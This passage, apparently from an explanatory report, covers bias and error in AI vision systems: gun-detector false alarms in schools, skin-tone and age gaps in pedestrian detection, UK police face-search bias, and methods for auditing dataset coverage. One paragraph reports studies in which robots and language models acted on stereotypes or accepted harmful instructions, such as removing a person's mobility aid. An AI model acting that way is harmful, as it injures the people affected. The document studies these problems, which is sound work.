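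Allen remembers the pose differently. He said he was holding the bag in both hands with one finger extended, and that officers told him it resembled a gun, according to a report from the television station WBAL cited in BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student’s Bag of Chips for Weapon*. When police showed him the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

The inspector general's explanation makes it less likely that the software lacked only pictures of snack bags. It is compatible with a shortage of training images of people holding small, shiny, harmless objects at an angle near the hip. The detector may also have learned to use the way people hold guns as a shortcut for detecting them. But a low threshold or an ambiguous picture could explain the alert equally well, and Omnilert's reviewers also forwarded the image. No one has confirmed that a data gap caused the Kenwood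 alert. Omnilert could test this by counting the images of such poses in its training set, then retraining the detector with more of them and running it on the same video.

The inspector general also concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias". According to The Banner, this is because the software focuses on a moving object and does not consider anyone's race or gender. But a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more errors for people with darker skin, for example if a dark object stands out less clearly against a dark hand, or if few people in the training images have dark skin. To measure a difference, investigators would need to compare false alarms among students of different races, allowing for how often each group appears on camera.

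Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner that he still believes racial bias played a part. He distrusts the technology's use on Black people, particularly those with dark skin, and asks whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. Analyzing the software can't answer that question, because it concerns a human decision. A single alert also can't show whether the software makes more errors for Black students.

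### The lawsuit over the alert

On 17 November 2026, the four students filed a lawsuit in Baltimore County Circuit Court against Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. They allege negligence, false imprisonment and unreasonable search, among other claims. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

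Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) says that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun to the school, and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. These are the students' allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If the score was 90%, a modestly higher threshold would not have prevented the alert. A false alert with a score that high would also point more to a shortage of hard negatives than to a borderline image, although a badly calibrated detector can give high scores to unclear images too.

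Omnilert apologised to the students and said what happened to them should not have happened, but it defended the alert. In the statement WCBM quotes, the company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". On this view, the software worked correctly if it passed a suspicious image to a person. That defence makes sense if reviewers reliably stop false alarms. At Kenwood, Omnilert's own reviewers let one through, and although safety officials correctly cancelled it, that did not stop the police.

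A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved the students elsewhere while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. No one can attribute an alert like this to a data gap without knowing what the camera recorded.

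Maryland is studying how its public middle and high schools detect weapons. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects. Parents and researchers therefore won't be able to use the reports to compare false-alarm rates between districts with different detectors.

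### A clarinet, a Wi-Fi trial and a missed handgun

In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a gun detector flagged a student's clarinet. The vendor, ZeroEyes, has people review alerts before it sends them out. The company denied that the system had made an error and said the student had been holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle.

A data gap is again a plausible explanation. If the training set contained many rifles in this position but no musical instruments, training would have done little to teach the detector the difference. However, the reviewers would have known what a clarinet is and still treated the picture as a threat, which suggests an ambiguous image or a deliberately cautious policy. ZeroEyes' defence also implies that whether the alert was an error depends on the detector's task. The alert was false if the task is to find guns, but could be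 correct if the task is to find anything a cautious person would want to check. In the latter case, labelling the clarinet "not a gun" would train the detector for a different purpose.

A trial in Hempfield, Pennsylvania, used Wi-Fi sensing instead of cameras. The system infers what someone is carrying from how people and objects disturb radio signals. It doesn't learn from photographs, so missing photographs can't explain its errors, and the trial doesn't support any conclusion about camera-based detectors. The system's training recordings could still have a gap, such as too few harmless metal objects, but the evidence for that would have to come from radio data.

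Omnilert's system has also faced criticism for missing a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, then killed himself. In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. It also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit the system.

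The school district said after the shooting that the gunman had not been close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. If so, the camera position caused the failure, and a training-data gap is a less likely explanation, because more pictures of handguns would not have helped the software find one that the cameras couldn't show clearly. If the recordings did show the handgun clearly, a gap would be plausible. An investigator could settle much of this by measuring how many pixels the gun occupied in each frame and showing the same frames to people who didn't know what to look for.

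Moving a camera closer, or adding another one, would improve the image for both the software and the people who review its alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Even with excellent training data, most of a detector's alerts would be false if harmless objects far outnumbered guns. Suppose that one in every 10 million held objects on camera is a real gun, and that the detector raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 100,000. Among 10 million objects, there would be one gun and about 100 false alarms. Even if the detector never missed a gun, only about one alert in 101 would be real.

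A general formula gives the share of alerts that are real:

real share = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of sightings that are guns, r is the recall, and f is the share of harmless objects that cause a false alarm. In the table, p is fixed at one in 10 million and r is set to 1, meaning that the detector finds every gun.

| Harmless objects that cause a false alarm | False alarms in 10 million sightings | Alerts that are real |
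|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 in 2 |

For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to be as rare as guns. Training on better hard negatives could reduce false alarms without making the detector miss more guns. A higher alert threshold could also reduce them, but the detector would miss more guns. Suppose a higher threshold cut false alarms from 100 to 10 and caused the detector to miss one gun in five. The share of alerts that were real would rise from 1% to about 7%, and a school would have to decide whether that was worth the missed guns.

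A large camera network can produce many false alarms even when it is very unlikely to misread any given object. Baltimore County's schools had connected more than 7,000 cameras by spring 2024. If each camera recorded 1,000 held objects a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 objects would produce about 70 false alarms a day. The object count and false-alarm rate are illustrative, but the calculation shows why such a system needs people to filter its output.

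According to the inspector general's figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring stage removed 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Out of every 2,500 initial flags, about 100 reached the schools and fewer than one required a call to the police. These results are roughly what the base-rate calculation predicts, and don't by themselves indicate poor training data.

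The students' lawsuit cites the same investigation to support its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews points out that the finding was narrower, since some of the alerts that didn't require police were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. Mistaking a realistic toy gun for a weapon is more understandable than mistaking a phone for one, and better hard negatives might prevent only the second error.

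Human review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. In the example with one gun and 100 false alarms, a reviewer who passes the gun and rejects 96% of the false alarms leaves four, so one alert in five is real. A second reviewer with the same success rate, whose errors were independent of the first reviewer's, would leave 0.16 false alarms for every real one, and about 86% of alerts would be real. The benefit will usually be smaller, because a reviewer is more likely to misread an image that a colleague has misread, and may trust an alert because the software and a colleague have already accepted it.

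What the alleged 90% score at Kenwood means also depends on how common guns are among held objects. Suppose half of the held objects in a training set are guns, and a calibrated detector gives an image a score of 90%. A gun is then nine times as likely as a harmless object to produce such an image. If only one held object in 10 million is a gun where the detector is used, the same image has about a nine in 10 million chance of showing a gun. Omnilert may calculate its scores differently, and its users may also consider other information about the scene. Still, a principal who sees "90%" on a phone could easily read it as the chance that a student has a gun, even though fewer than 1% of the alerts that schools received required police.

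### Skin tone and the object in the hand

In April 2020, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google's Vision service, a general image-labelling system, on photographs of hands holding a handheld thermometer. The service labelled the thermometer a "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and an "electronic device" in a light-skinned hand. The two photographs also differed in other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of skin tone. The testers then covered the dark-skinned hand with a salmon-coloured overlay and resubmitted the photograph, which came closer to changing only the skin tone, as a fair test would. This time the service labelled the thermometer a "monocular".

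The overlay kept the thermometer, the grip and the background the same, so it provides better evidence than the original pair of photographs. But it also altered the shading of the hand and its contrast with the object. If "gun" scored only slightly higher than the other labels, almost any small change to the image might have replaced it. The test shows that the appearance of the hand could change the label in one image, but it doesn't show how often this happened or that darker skin generally made the error more likely.

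Google apologised and said its own investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. It said it had adjusted the service's confidence scores to report firearms more accurately. This reply doesn't rule out a bias. Suppose the service mislabels 30 of 1,000 harmless objects in dark-skinned hands and 10 of 1,000 in light-skinned hands. Errors then occur across skin tones, as Google said, but are three times as common for dark skin. A stricter threshold might not remove the difference either. If it cut the errors to six and one, they would be six times as common for dark skin as for light.

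A data gap could have caused the thermometer error in at least two ways. The training set might have contained too few pictures of dark-skinned hands holding everyday devices, or guns might have appeared in a larger share of its pictures of dark-skinned hands than of light-skinned ones. Both explanations are inferences, because AlgorithmWatch tested the service without access to its training images.

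Testers could now use image-editing models to repeat the experiment on a much larger scale. They could change the skin tone in each photograph in several steps while keeping the object, grip, clothing and lighting the same, then count how often a detector reported a weapon at the threshold it uses in practice. They would also need to check that the editing itself didn't cause any difference, for example by making small changes to photographs without altering the skin. A result for a general-purpose vision-language model wouldn't necessarily apply to a specialised detector such as Gun Detect, which has its own training data and review process.

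The choice of test objects also matters, because false alarms are rare in ordinary scenes. If the true rates were one in 100,000 for one skin tone and two in 100,000 for another, a test with a million ordinary objects for each would produce about 10 and 20 false alarms, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Testing with thermometers, phones and shiny packets held in gun-like grips would produce more errors from fewer images, making a real difference between skin tones easier to detect.

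## Differences in error by skin tone, age and sex

A training set can also lack certain kinds of people, whatever they are carrying. To find out whether a detector misses some groups more than others, researchers label the people in a test set by group and compare the miss rates. But if one group appears smaller in the images, or more often at night or behind parked cars, its miss rate will be higher for those reasons alone.

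### Skin tone and the fit of the box

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detectors on pedestrians in BDD100K, a driving dataset from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They grouped people as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned using the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns. Annotators often disagreed about small images, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images. The table shows the detectors' average precision.

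| People tested | Overlap required | Lighter skin (%) | Darker skin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| All | 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Only those not partly hidden | 50% | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Only those not partly hidden | 75% | 74.6 | 62.1 |

The detectors found the two groups about equally well, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less closely. A car can still brake for someone whose box is slightly wrong, so the 11-point difference at 75% overlap doesn't mean that the car would miss an extra 11% of darker-skinned people.

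The difference remained when the researchers excluded partly hidden people, so occlusion doesn't explain it. To check the effect of lighting, they used a detector trained on BDD100K itself. At 75% overlap, it scored 63.9% for lighter skin and 58.4% for darker skin by day. At night it scored 41.7% for lighter skin and 53.2% for darker skin, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

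Held objects could also affect the result. Wilson and colleagues note that "person" boxes in BDD100K often include umbrellas and suitcases, but generally don't in COCO, the dataset on which the eight detectors had trained. Suppose a detector draws a box 60 cm wide around a person, and the annotator's box is 90 cm wide because it includes a suitcase. The overlap is 67%, which passes the 50% test but fails the 75% one. If the 100 darker-skinned people carried more than the others, that would lower their scores. Counting the bags and umbrellas in each group would test this explanation.

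The sample is also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a five-point difference would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors scored lower on darker-skinned people at 75% overlap, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate studies would be.

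### A skin-tone gap that almost disappeared

A larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from driving datasets, using Wilson and colleagues' skin-tone labels for 3,513 people. In the first version, the detectors missed an average of 38.6% of darker-skinned and 31.1% of lighter-skinned pedestrians, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The latest version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a difference of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant.

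Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the original difference. Both missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people, about 30 percentage points above their rates for lighter-skinned people. The average difference among the other six detectors was only 0.24 points. The latest version breaks the results down by image contrast, and the same two detectors miss only about 2–5% of darker-skinned people at each contrast level. The detectors and the number of labels stayed the same, so such a large change probably came from correcting an error in the first analysis.

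King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* still gives the old figure of "just over 7.5%" and names the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause. But Li and colleagues tested detectors that others had already trained and didn't vary the training data, so their study could not have established that cause even if the difference had held up.

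### Why detectors miss more children

The difference by age persists in the latest version, in which the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the gap is slightly larger than in the first version. Better detectors did not have a smaller gap. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, the weakest detector, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children.

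Children made up only 3% of the people with age labels, so Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had distorted the comparison. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test set, and the gap remained. This check doesn't show whether the detectors' training sets had too few children.

Children also appear smaller in images, and small objects are harder to detect. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at about 32 metres. Researchers should compare children with adults who look equally tall in the image to test whether training data causes the difference in errors. They should also compare children with adults at the same distance to find out who is in more danger, because a car has the same space to stop for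 either.

A simulator can place different people in the same scenes. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, put one type of pedestrian at a time into a simulated town and ran a detector called DETR on about 1,000 images of each. DETR detected people with small bodies less well, but for people close to the car, its confidence scores for correct detections did not differ by body size. This suggests that much of the age gap comes from children appearing smaller in the image. More pictures of children, especially distant ones, might still help, but a higher-resolution camera could help too.

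*Beyond Overall Accuracy* studied posture instead of age, but it shows how to check for the effect of size in real images. The study ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, then repeated the analysis on only those more than 110 pixels tall. The differences between postures stayed in the same direction. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 4.9 percentage points lower for people with a bent elbow. These people are often carrying something, pushing a cart or using a phone. Only a quarter of the pedestrians had a bent elbow, so the less common posture was easier to detect. But hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body, so someone whose legs are behind a loaded trolley could be harder to detect than someone holding a small box to the chest.

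Detectors miss men and women at similar rates overall, but the gap appears to grow in the dark. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, the average miss rates were almost identical by day, but the rate for women was 3.5 points higher at night. The age gap averaged 21.6 points in rain, about the same as in dry weather. It was no longer statistically significant for three detectors, but that may reflect a small sample. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that only 20 children were included.

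These are tests of research detectors on single images. According to Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*, the robotaxi company Waymo responded to the first version by pointing out that its cars don't rely on camera images alone. A laser scanner should be less affected by skin tone in poor light, but it receives fewer reflections from a small body than from a large one. Li and colleagues left out people who were more than slightly hidden, so their figures are of little use for judging how well detectors find a child behind a large box or a pushchair.

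### Test sets made for comparing groups

Most driving datasets have no labels for skin tone or age, so researchers have to add them afterwards. Meta's FACET, released in 2023, was designed for comparing errors between groups of people. Expert annotators drew boxes around 50,000 people in its 32,000 images and recorded details such as apparent skin tone, hair type, lighting and the person's category (nurse or guitarist, for example). They rated skin tone on the ten-point Monk scale and could give a range of tones instead of a single one, because lighting changes how skin looks.

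Results on the FACET dataset can depend on how researchers select the images. Pathiraja and colleagues ran DETR on the whole set and found that it detected people with the lightest skin best and those with the darkest skin worst. When they took an equal sample of 1,000 images for each tone, it still generally found a larger share of lighter-skinned people. But when they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it found darker-skinned people more reliably than lighter-skinned people, although its confidence scores were still higher for lighter-skinned people.

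They suggest that the mix of people in a scene affects how the detector distributes its boxes. The filter probably also left images with fewer people, shown larger, because a photograph of a crowd is less likely to pass it than a portrait. If this effect differed by skin tone, it could reverse the ranking without any change in how skin tone itself affects detection.

The effect of lighting was also unexpected. DETR did about equally well on people with lighter and darker skin in images that annotators had labelled as dimly lit, but better on those with lighter skin in well-lit images. Skin tone made little difference in the simulator, but there was only one pedestrian for each tone, with little more than the face and hands uncovered. The researchers suspect that clothing, umbrellas and raincoats also matter, but they couldn't test this because the simulator had a fixed catalogue of pedestrians.

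Another weakness of such datasets is that most of the people in them never agreed to take part. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, addresses this with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess them. The dataset also marks body parts and records poses, lighting and interactions with objects, so researchers can look for the cause of a difference in error.

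Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Simple counts would not have revealed this explanation. As with mobility aids, the more varied group may need more examples. FHIBE is still small for studying combinations of features. Dividing its 1,981 people by ten skin tones, three age bands and two sexes would leave an average of 33 in each group, and separating those who are holding something would make the groups smaller still.

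### False matches and missed matches

Unlike a pedestrian detector, face recognition judges whether two pictures show the same person. A false match links pictures of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two pictures of the same person. In a police search, a false match can direct officers to an innocent person, while a missed match can leave the suspect unidentified. At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through and a missed match delays a legitimate traveller.

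Missed matches and false matches often have different causes, according to *FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software. Missed matches depend strongly on picture quality. Underexposure can make them more common for dark-skinned people, overexposure for fair-skinned people, and a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, when the software scores different people in one group as more similar to each other than different people in another group. NIST says that too few training images of the group can cause this. A better camera might therefore correct a difference between groups in missed matches, while a difference in false matches is more likely to need a change to the software or its training data.

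NIST compares false-match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It sets each product's threshold so that about three in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a match, then reports the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them. Each comparison pairs pictures of two people of the same sex, age band and region of birth, which is a harder test than comparing random strangers and closer to what happens when a search returns someone who looks like the suspect.

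False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. The identity-verification company Verihubs quotes an example from a 2022 NIST report in which the same threshold produced one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 or over. The second rate is roughly 700 times the first. These two groups are an extreme pair, and NIST's results for individual products, last updated in March 2025, are a better guide for choosing software.

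Searching a large database magnifies small error rates. If the software compares a picture separately with each of N others, and each comparison has a probability f of a false match, then:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose a database has a million pictures of people from the same group as the person in the search picture. If each comparison has a one in 100 million chance of a false match, about 1% of searches for someone who isn't in the database would return a false match. If the chance is one in 10 million, about 9.5% would. NIST cautions that some search software doesn't make separate comparisons, so its error rates have to be measured in actual searches.

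### The UK police face search

British police can compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million custody photographs. They make about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID software. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the version in use. NPL (2025) evaluated it with a dataset the Metropolitan Police had assembled for comparing demographic groups.

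At the setting the police used, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the database. The Home Office acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives NPL's figures for how often, at a lower threshold, a search for someone not in the database returned a false match.

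| Person in the search picture | Searches with a false match (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04 |
| Asian | 4.0 |
| Black | 5.5 |
| Black man | 0.4 |
| Black woman | 9.9 |

A thousand searches of this kind would produce about 99 false matches for Black women and four for Black men. A single figure for Black people hides this 25-fold difference, just as an overall miss rate can hide how often a system misses wheelchair users. Reports disagree about age. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (Biometric Update) mentions higher error rates for older people, whereas *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes a bias against the young. Both could be right if one refers to missed matches and the other to false matches.

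The police disagreed among themselves about the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A lower threshold returns more names, which makes a search look more productive, but some of the extra names belong to innocent people, who would disproportionately be Black women.

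The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. Such checks reduce the number of innocent people under suspicion but don't necessarily reduce the inequality between groups. If reviewers rejected 95% of false matches for every group, the rates in the table would fall to a twentieth, but Black women's rate would still be 25 times Black men's.

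NPL's test measured errors but didn't examine Cognitec's training data, so it can't establish that missing data caused the errors. The software was old, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias. This suggests that the differences were avoidable, although the company did not attribute the improvement to new training data. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. NPL has also tested software from another company, Idemia, for a planned national service, according to a separate Home Office summary.

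A deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Enough examples, wrong associations

Adding pictures of an underrepresented group can correct a shortage of examples but can leave stereotypes in place. Suppose a training set has 1,000 captioned photographs of each of two groups, and the captions mention crime in 50 photographs of the first group and 10 of the second. A model can learn to associate "criminal" with the first group even though both groups have the same number of photographs. A similar association between dark skin and guns could have caused the thermometer error in Google's image-labelling service.

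Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested for such associations in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022). They simulated a robot controlled by a published method that relied on CLIP to connect words with pictures. They gave it blocks with passport-style photographs of people of different races and sexes, and 62 commands, such as to put "the doctor" or "the criminal" into a box. Nothing in the photographs showed anyone's job or criminal record, so the right response to many of the commands was to do nothing.

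The robot often chose someone anyway. It picked men 8% more often than women overall, and picked Black women least. Compared with white men, it chose Black men as "criminals" 10% more often and Latino men as "janitors" 10% more often. It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity as the doctor. The photographs were clear and similarly framed, so poor light and small size can't explain the results. The experiment used one control method and a model that is now several years old, so it doesn't show how often current robots make such choices.

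Newer tests use language models, which can plan in words. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked such models to judge instructions for robots. The models accepted some that were plainly harmful, including taking away a person's mobility aid. A robot that follows such an instruction may have recognised both the person and the aid correctly.

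Researchers using FHIBE found similar associations in models that interpret pictures. When asked neutral questions about people's occupations, some models described them as thieves, drug dealers or sex workers, and did so more often for people with certain combinations of pronouns and ancestry.

Driving decisions can also be biased. Human drivers show racial and gender biases when deciding whether to let pedestrians cross. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested language models and vision-language models on the same decision and found that they can show such biases. A miss rate would not reveal this problem, because a car can detect two pedestrians equally well and still stop for only one. Testers could measure it by changing only the pedestrian's appearance and comparing how often the car gives way.

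## Auditing a dataset by counting what it contains

Measuring a detector's error rates requires a trained model and a test set that includes the people in question. A developer can look for coverage gaps before training anything by counting how many images show each kind of person, object and situation. Combinations need counting too, because a dataset can contain many wheelchair users and many night scenes but hardly any wheelchair users at night.

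### Patterns below a threshold

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a systematic way to find such combinations. The auditor chooses the attributes that matter, such as lighting, and lists the values each can take, such as day and night. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and marks the rest with an X, meaning any value. If the attributes are the person, the light and the hands, the pattern (wheelchair, night, X) matches every image of a wheelchair user at night, whether or not the person is holding something. A pattern's coverage is the number of images that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold the auditor has set.

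Every narrower version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so the auditor looks only for maximal uncovered patterns. These fall below the threshold, but replacing any one of their fixed values with an X gives a broader pattern that reaches it.

Suppose a training set has 9,005 images of one person each, and the auditor sets the threshold at 50.

| Person | Day, empty hands | Day, holding something | Night, empty hands | Night, holding something |
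|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 180 |
| Wheelchair user | 90 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Three of the eight cells fall short, all of them in the second row. Two maximal uncovered patterns describe them.

| Maximal uncovered pattern | Images | Broader patterns, all covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user at night | 15 + 0 = 15 | Wheelchair users (125), night (1,395) |
| Wheelchair user holding something | 20 + 0 = 20 | Wheelchair users (125), holding something (1,700) |

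The empty cell, for wheelchair users who are holding something at night, belongs to both patterns and doesn't need an entry of its own.

A developer could bring both patterns up to 50 by adding 35 images of wheelchair users at night, 30 of them showing the person holding something. The three cells would then contain 20, 20 and 30 images, all still below 50. Each cell would now be a maximal uncovered pattern, because all the broader patterns would be covered. The list of gaps would grow from two to three even though the dataset had improved, so the number of gaps is a poor measure of the dataset's quality. Bringing every cell up to 50 would take 115 new images in all.

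Asudeh and colleagues tried the method on records of 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating software that predicts reoffending. They used four attributes (sex, age group, race and marital status) and a threshold of 10. Each value was covered on its own, but the method found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined just two values. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. A model trained on these records could wrongly predict that widowed Hispanic people in general will reoffend.

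### Searching without checking every pattern

Each attribute in a pattern can take any of its values or an X, so the number of possible patterns is:

patterns = (c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × (c₃ + 1) × …

Here each c is the number of values an attribute can take. The three attributes in the example give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. Ten attributes with five values each would give about 60 million.

A top-down search starts with the pattern that leaves every attribute unspecified, then fixes one more value at a time. When it reaches an uncovered pattern, it skips all the narrower patterns within it. In the example, it counts the whole dataset, the six single values and the 12 pairs of values, including the two uncovered patterns. It then counts only five of the eight full combinations, because the other three fall within those uncovered patterns. This saves just three counts out of 27, but the saving can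 be much larger when there are many attributes and broad gaps.

A bottom-up search counts the full combinations first, then adds those counts to get the totals for broader patterns. It skips any pattern broader than a covered one, so it works best when most patterns are covered.

The researchers' third method, DeepDiver, follows one branch down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs through broader uncovered patterns until it finds a maximal one. All patterns broader than that one are covered and all narrower ones are uncovered, so DeepDiver can skip them. In tests on a million Airbnb listings with 15 attributes, it was at least as fast as the other two methods at every threshold.

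No method can be fast in every case, because the list of results can be enormous. Suppose a dataset has 20 images and 20 yes-or-no attributes, and each image has only one "yes", each for a different attribute. With a threshold of 11, it has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. Real data is less extreme but can still produce long lists. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50. Only one fixed a single value, and fewer than 40 fixed two.

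Filling every gap is usually impossible. Ten attributes with five values each make about 9.8 million combinations, so collecting 50 images of each would require about 488 million images. Asudeh and colleagues therefore want an expert to rule out impossible combinations and decide which of the others matter. They also suggest searching only for patterns that specify values for one or two attributes. That search took about 10 seconds for 35 attributes.

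They regard narrow gaps as generally less harmful than broad ones, which is reasonable if harm depends on how many people a gap affects. But a single narrow gap can be fatal. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk. A search limited to pairs of values could miss a shortage of images with all three features, because each pair might be common enough. It isn't known whether Uber's training set had this gap.

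### Every pair at least once

Software testers have a similar problem because they can't run a program with every combination of its settings. Many faults depend on only two or three settings, so testers often include every pair or triple of values in at least one test. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible pairs or triples that occur in the tests. Researchers have applied the same measure to datasets.

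The example dataset has 12 possible pairs of values, such as "wheelchair user, night" and "night, holding something". All 12 occur at least once, so its pairwise coverage is 100%, even though it has two gaps at a threshold of 50. Seven of the eight triples occur, so its three-way coverage is 87.5%.

The two methods disagree because combinatorial coverage counts a combination as covered if it appears in just one image. That makes sense for ordinary software, where a single test can reveal a fault that occurs every time. But a detector is unlikely to learn what wheelchair users look like at night from one picture, and one picture isn't enough to measure a miss rate. Even with 15 test images, a single extra miss would raise the rate by almost seven percentage points. Combinatorial coverage is still a useful first check, because a combination that never occurs is a gap at any threshold.

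### Asking people about whole groups of images

These counts depend on labels for the chosen attributes. Purpose-built test sets such as FACET have labels for skin tone and lighting, but most training sets don't, and few record what people are holding.

Annotators can add the missing labels one image at a time. For a common group, they can stop after finding 50 examples, but they may have to look at almost every image to confirm that a rare group has fewer than 50. Checking therefore takes the most work for the groups most likely to have a gap.

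Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, reduced the number of questions needed by asking about groups of images. They showed online workers up to 50 faces at once and asked whether the group included at least one woman. If the answer was no, they needed no further questions about that group. If it was yes, they split the group in half and asked again. When a group contained a woman but its first half didn't, they could infer that the second half did. They stopped once they knew whether there were at least 50 women in the dataset.

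A test of the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, used 215 photographs of women and 1,307 of men. The method took 74 tasks to confirm that the set had at least 50 photographs of women, compared with 342 tasks when workers labelled one image at a time. Three workers did each task, and the majority answer counted. Across all the experiments on the site, 1.36% of individual answers were wrong.

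In the example with 9,005 images, the first round of questions about wheelchair users at night would cover 181 groups. If the 15 matching images were all in different groups, the other 166 groups would need no further questions. Each of the 15 would need at most 12 more, for a total of at most 361 questions. One question can also cover several rare groups. If fewer than 50 people in total have wheelchairs, walking frames or crutches, then fewer than 50 have any one of these aids.

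The workers' low error rate may not carry over to street scenes. Mousavi and colleagues used photographs of faces, and a woman's face is easier to spot among 50 portraits than a distant wheelchair among 50 dark streets. A mistaken "no" also does more harm here than in ordinary labelling, because it removes up to 50 images from the count. An auditor could use smaller groups for difficult attributes and check a sample of the rejected groups.

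### When a model guesses the labels

A model can label images far more cheaply than people can, but its training data may have the same gaps as the dataset being audited. Mousavi and colleagues ran DeepFace, a widely used face analysis program, on 3,000 faces, of which 20 were women's. One version was 96.5% accurate overall, but only 8% of the faces it labelled as women's really were.

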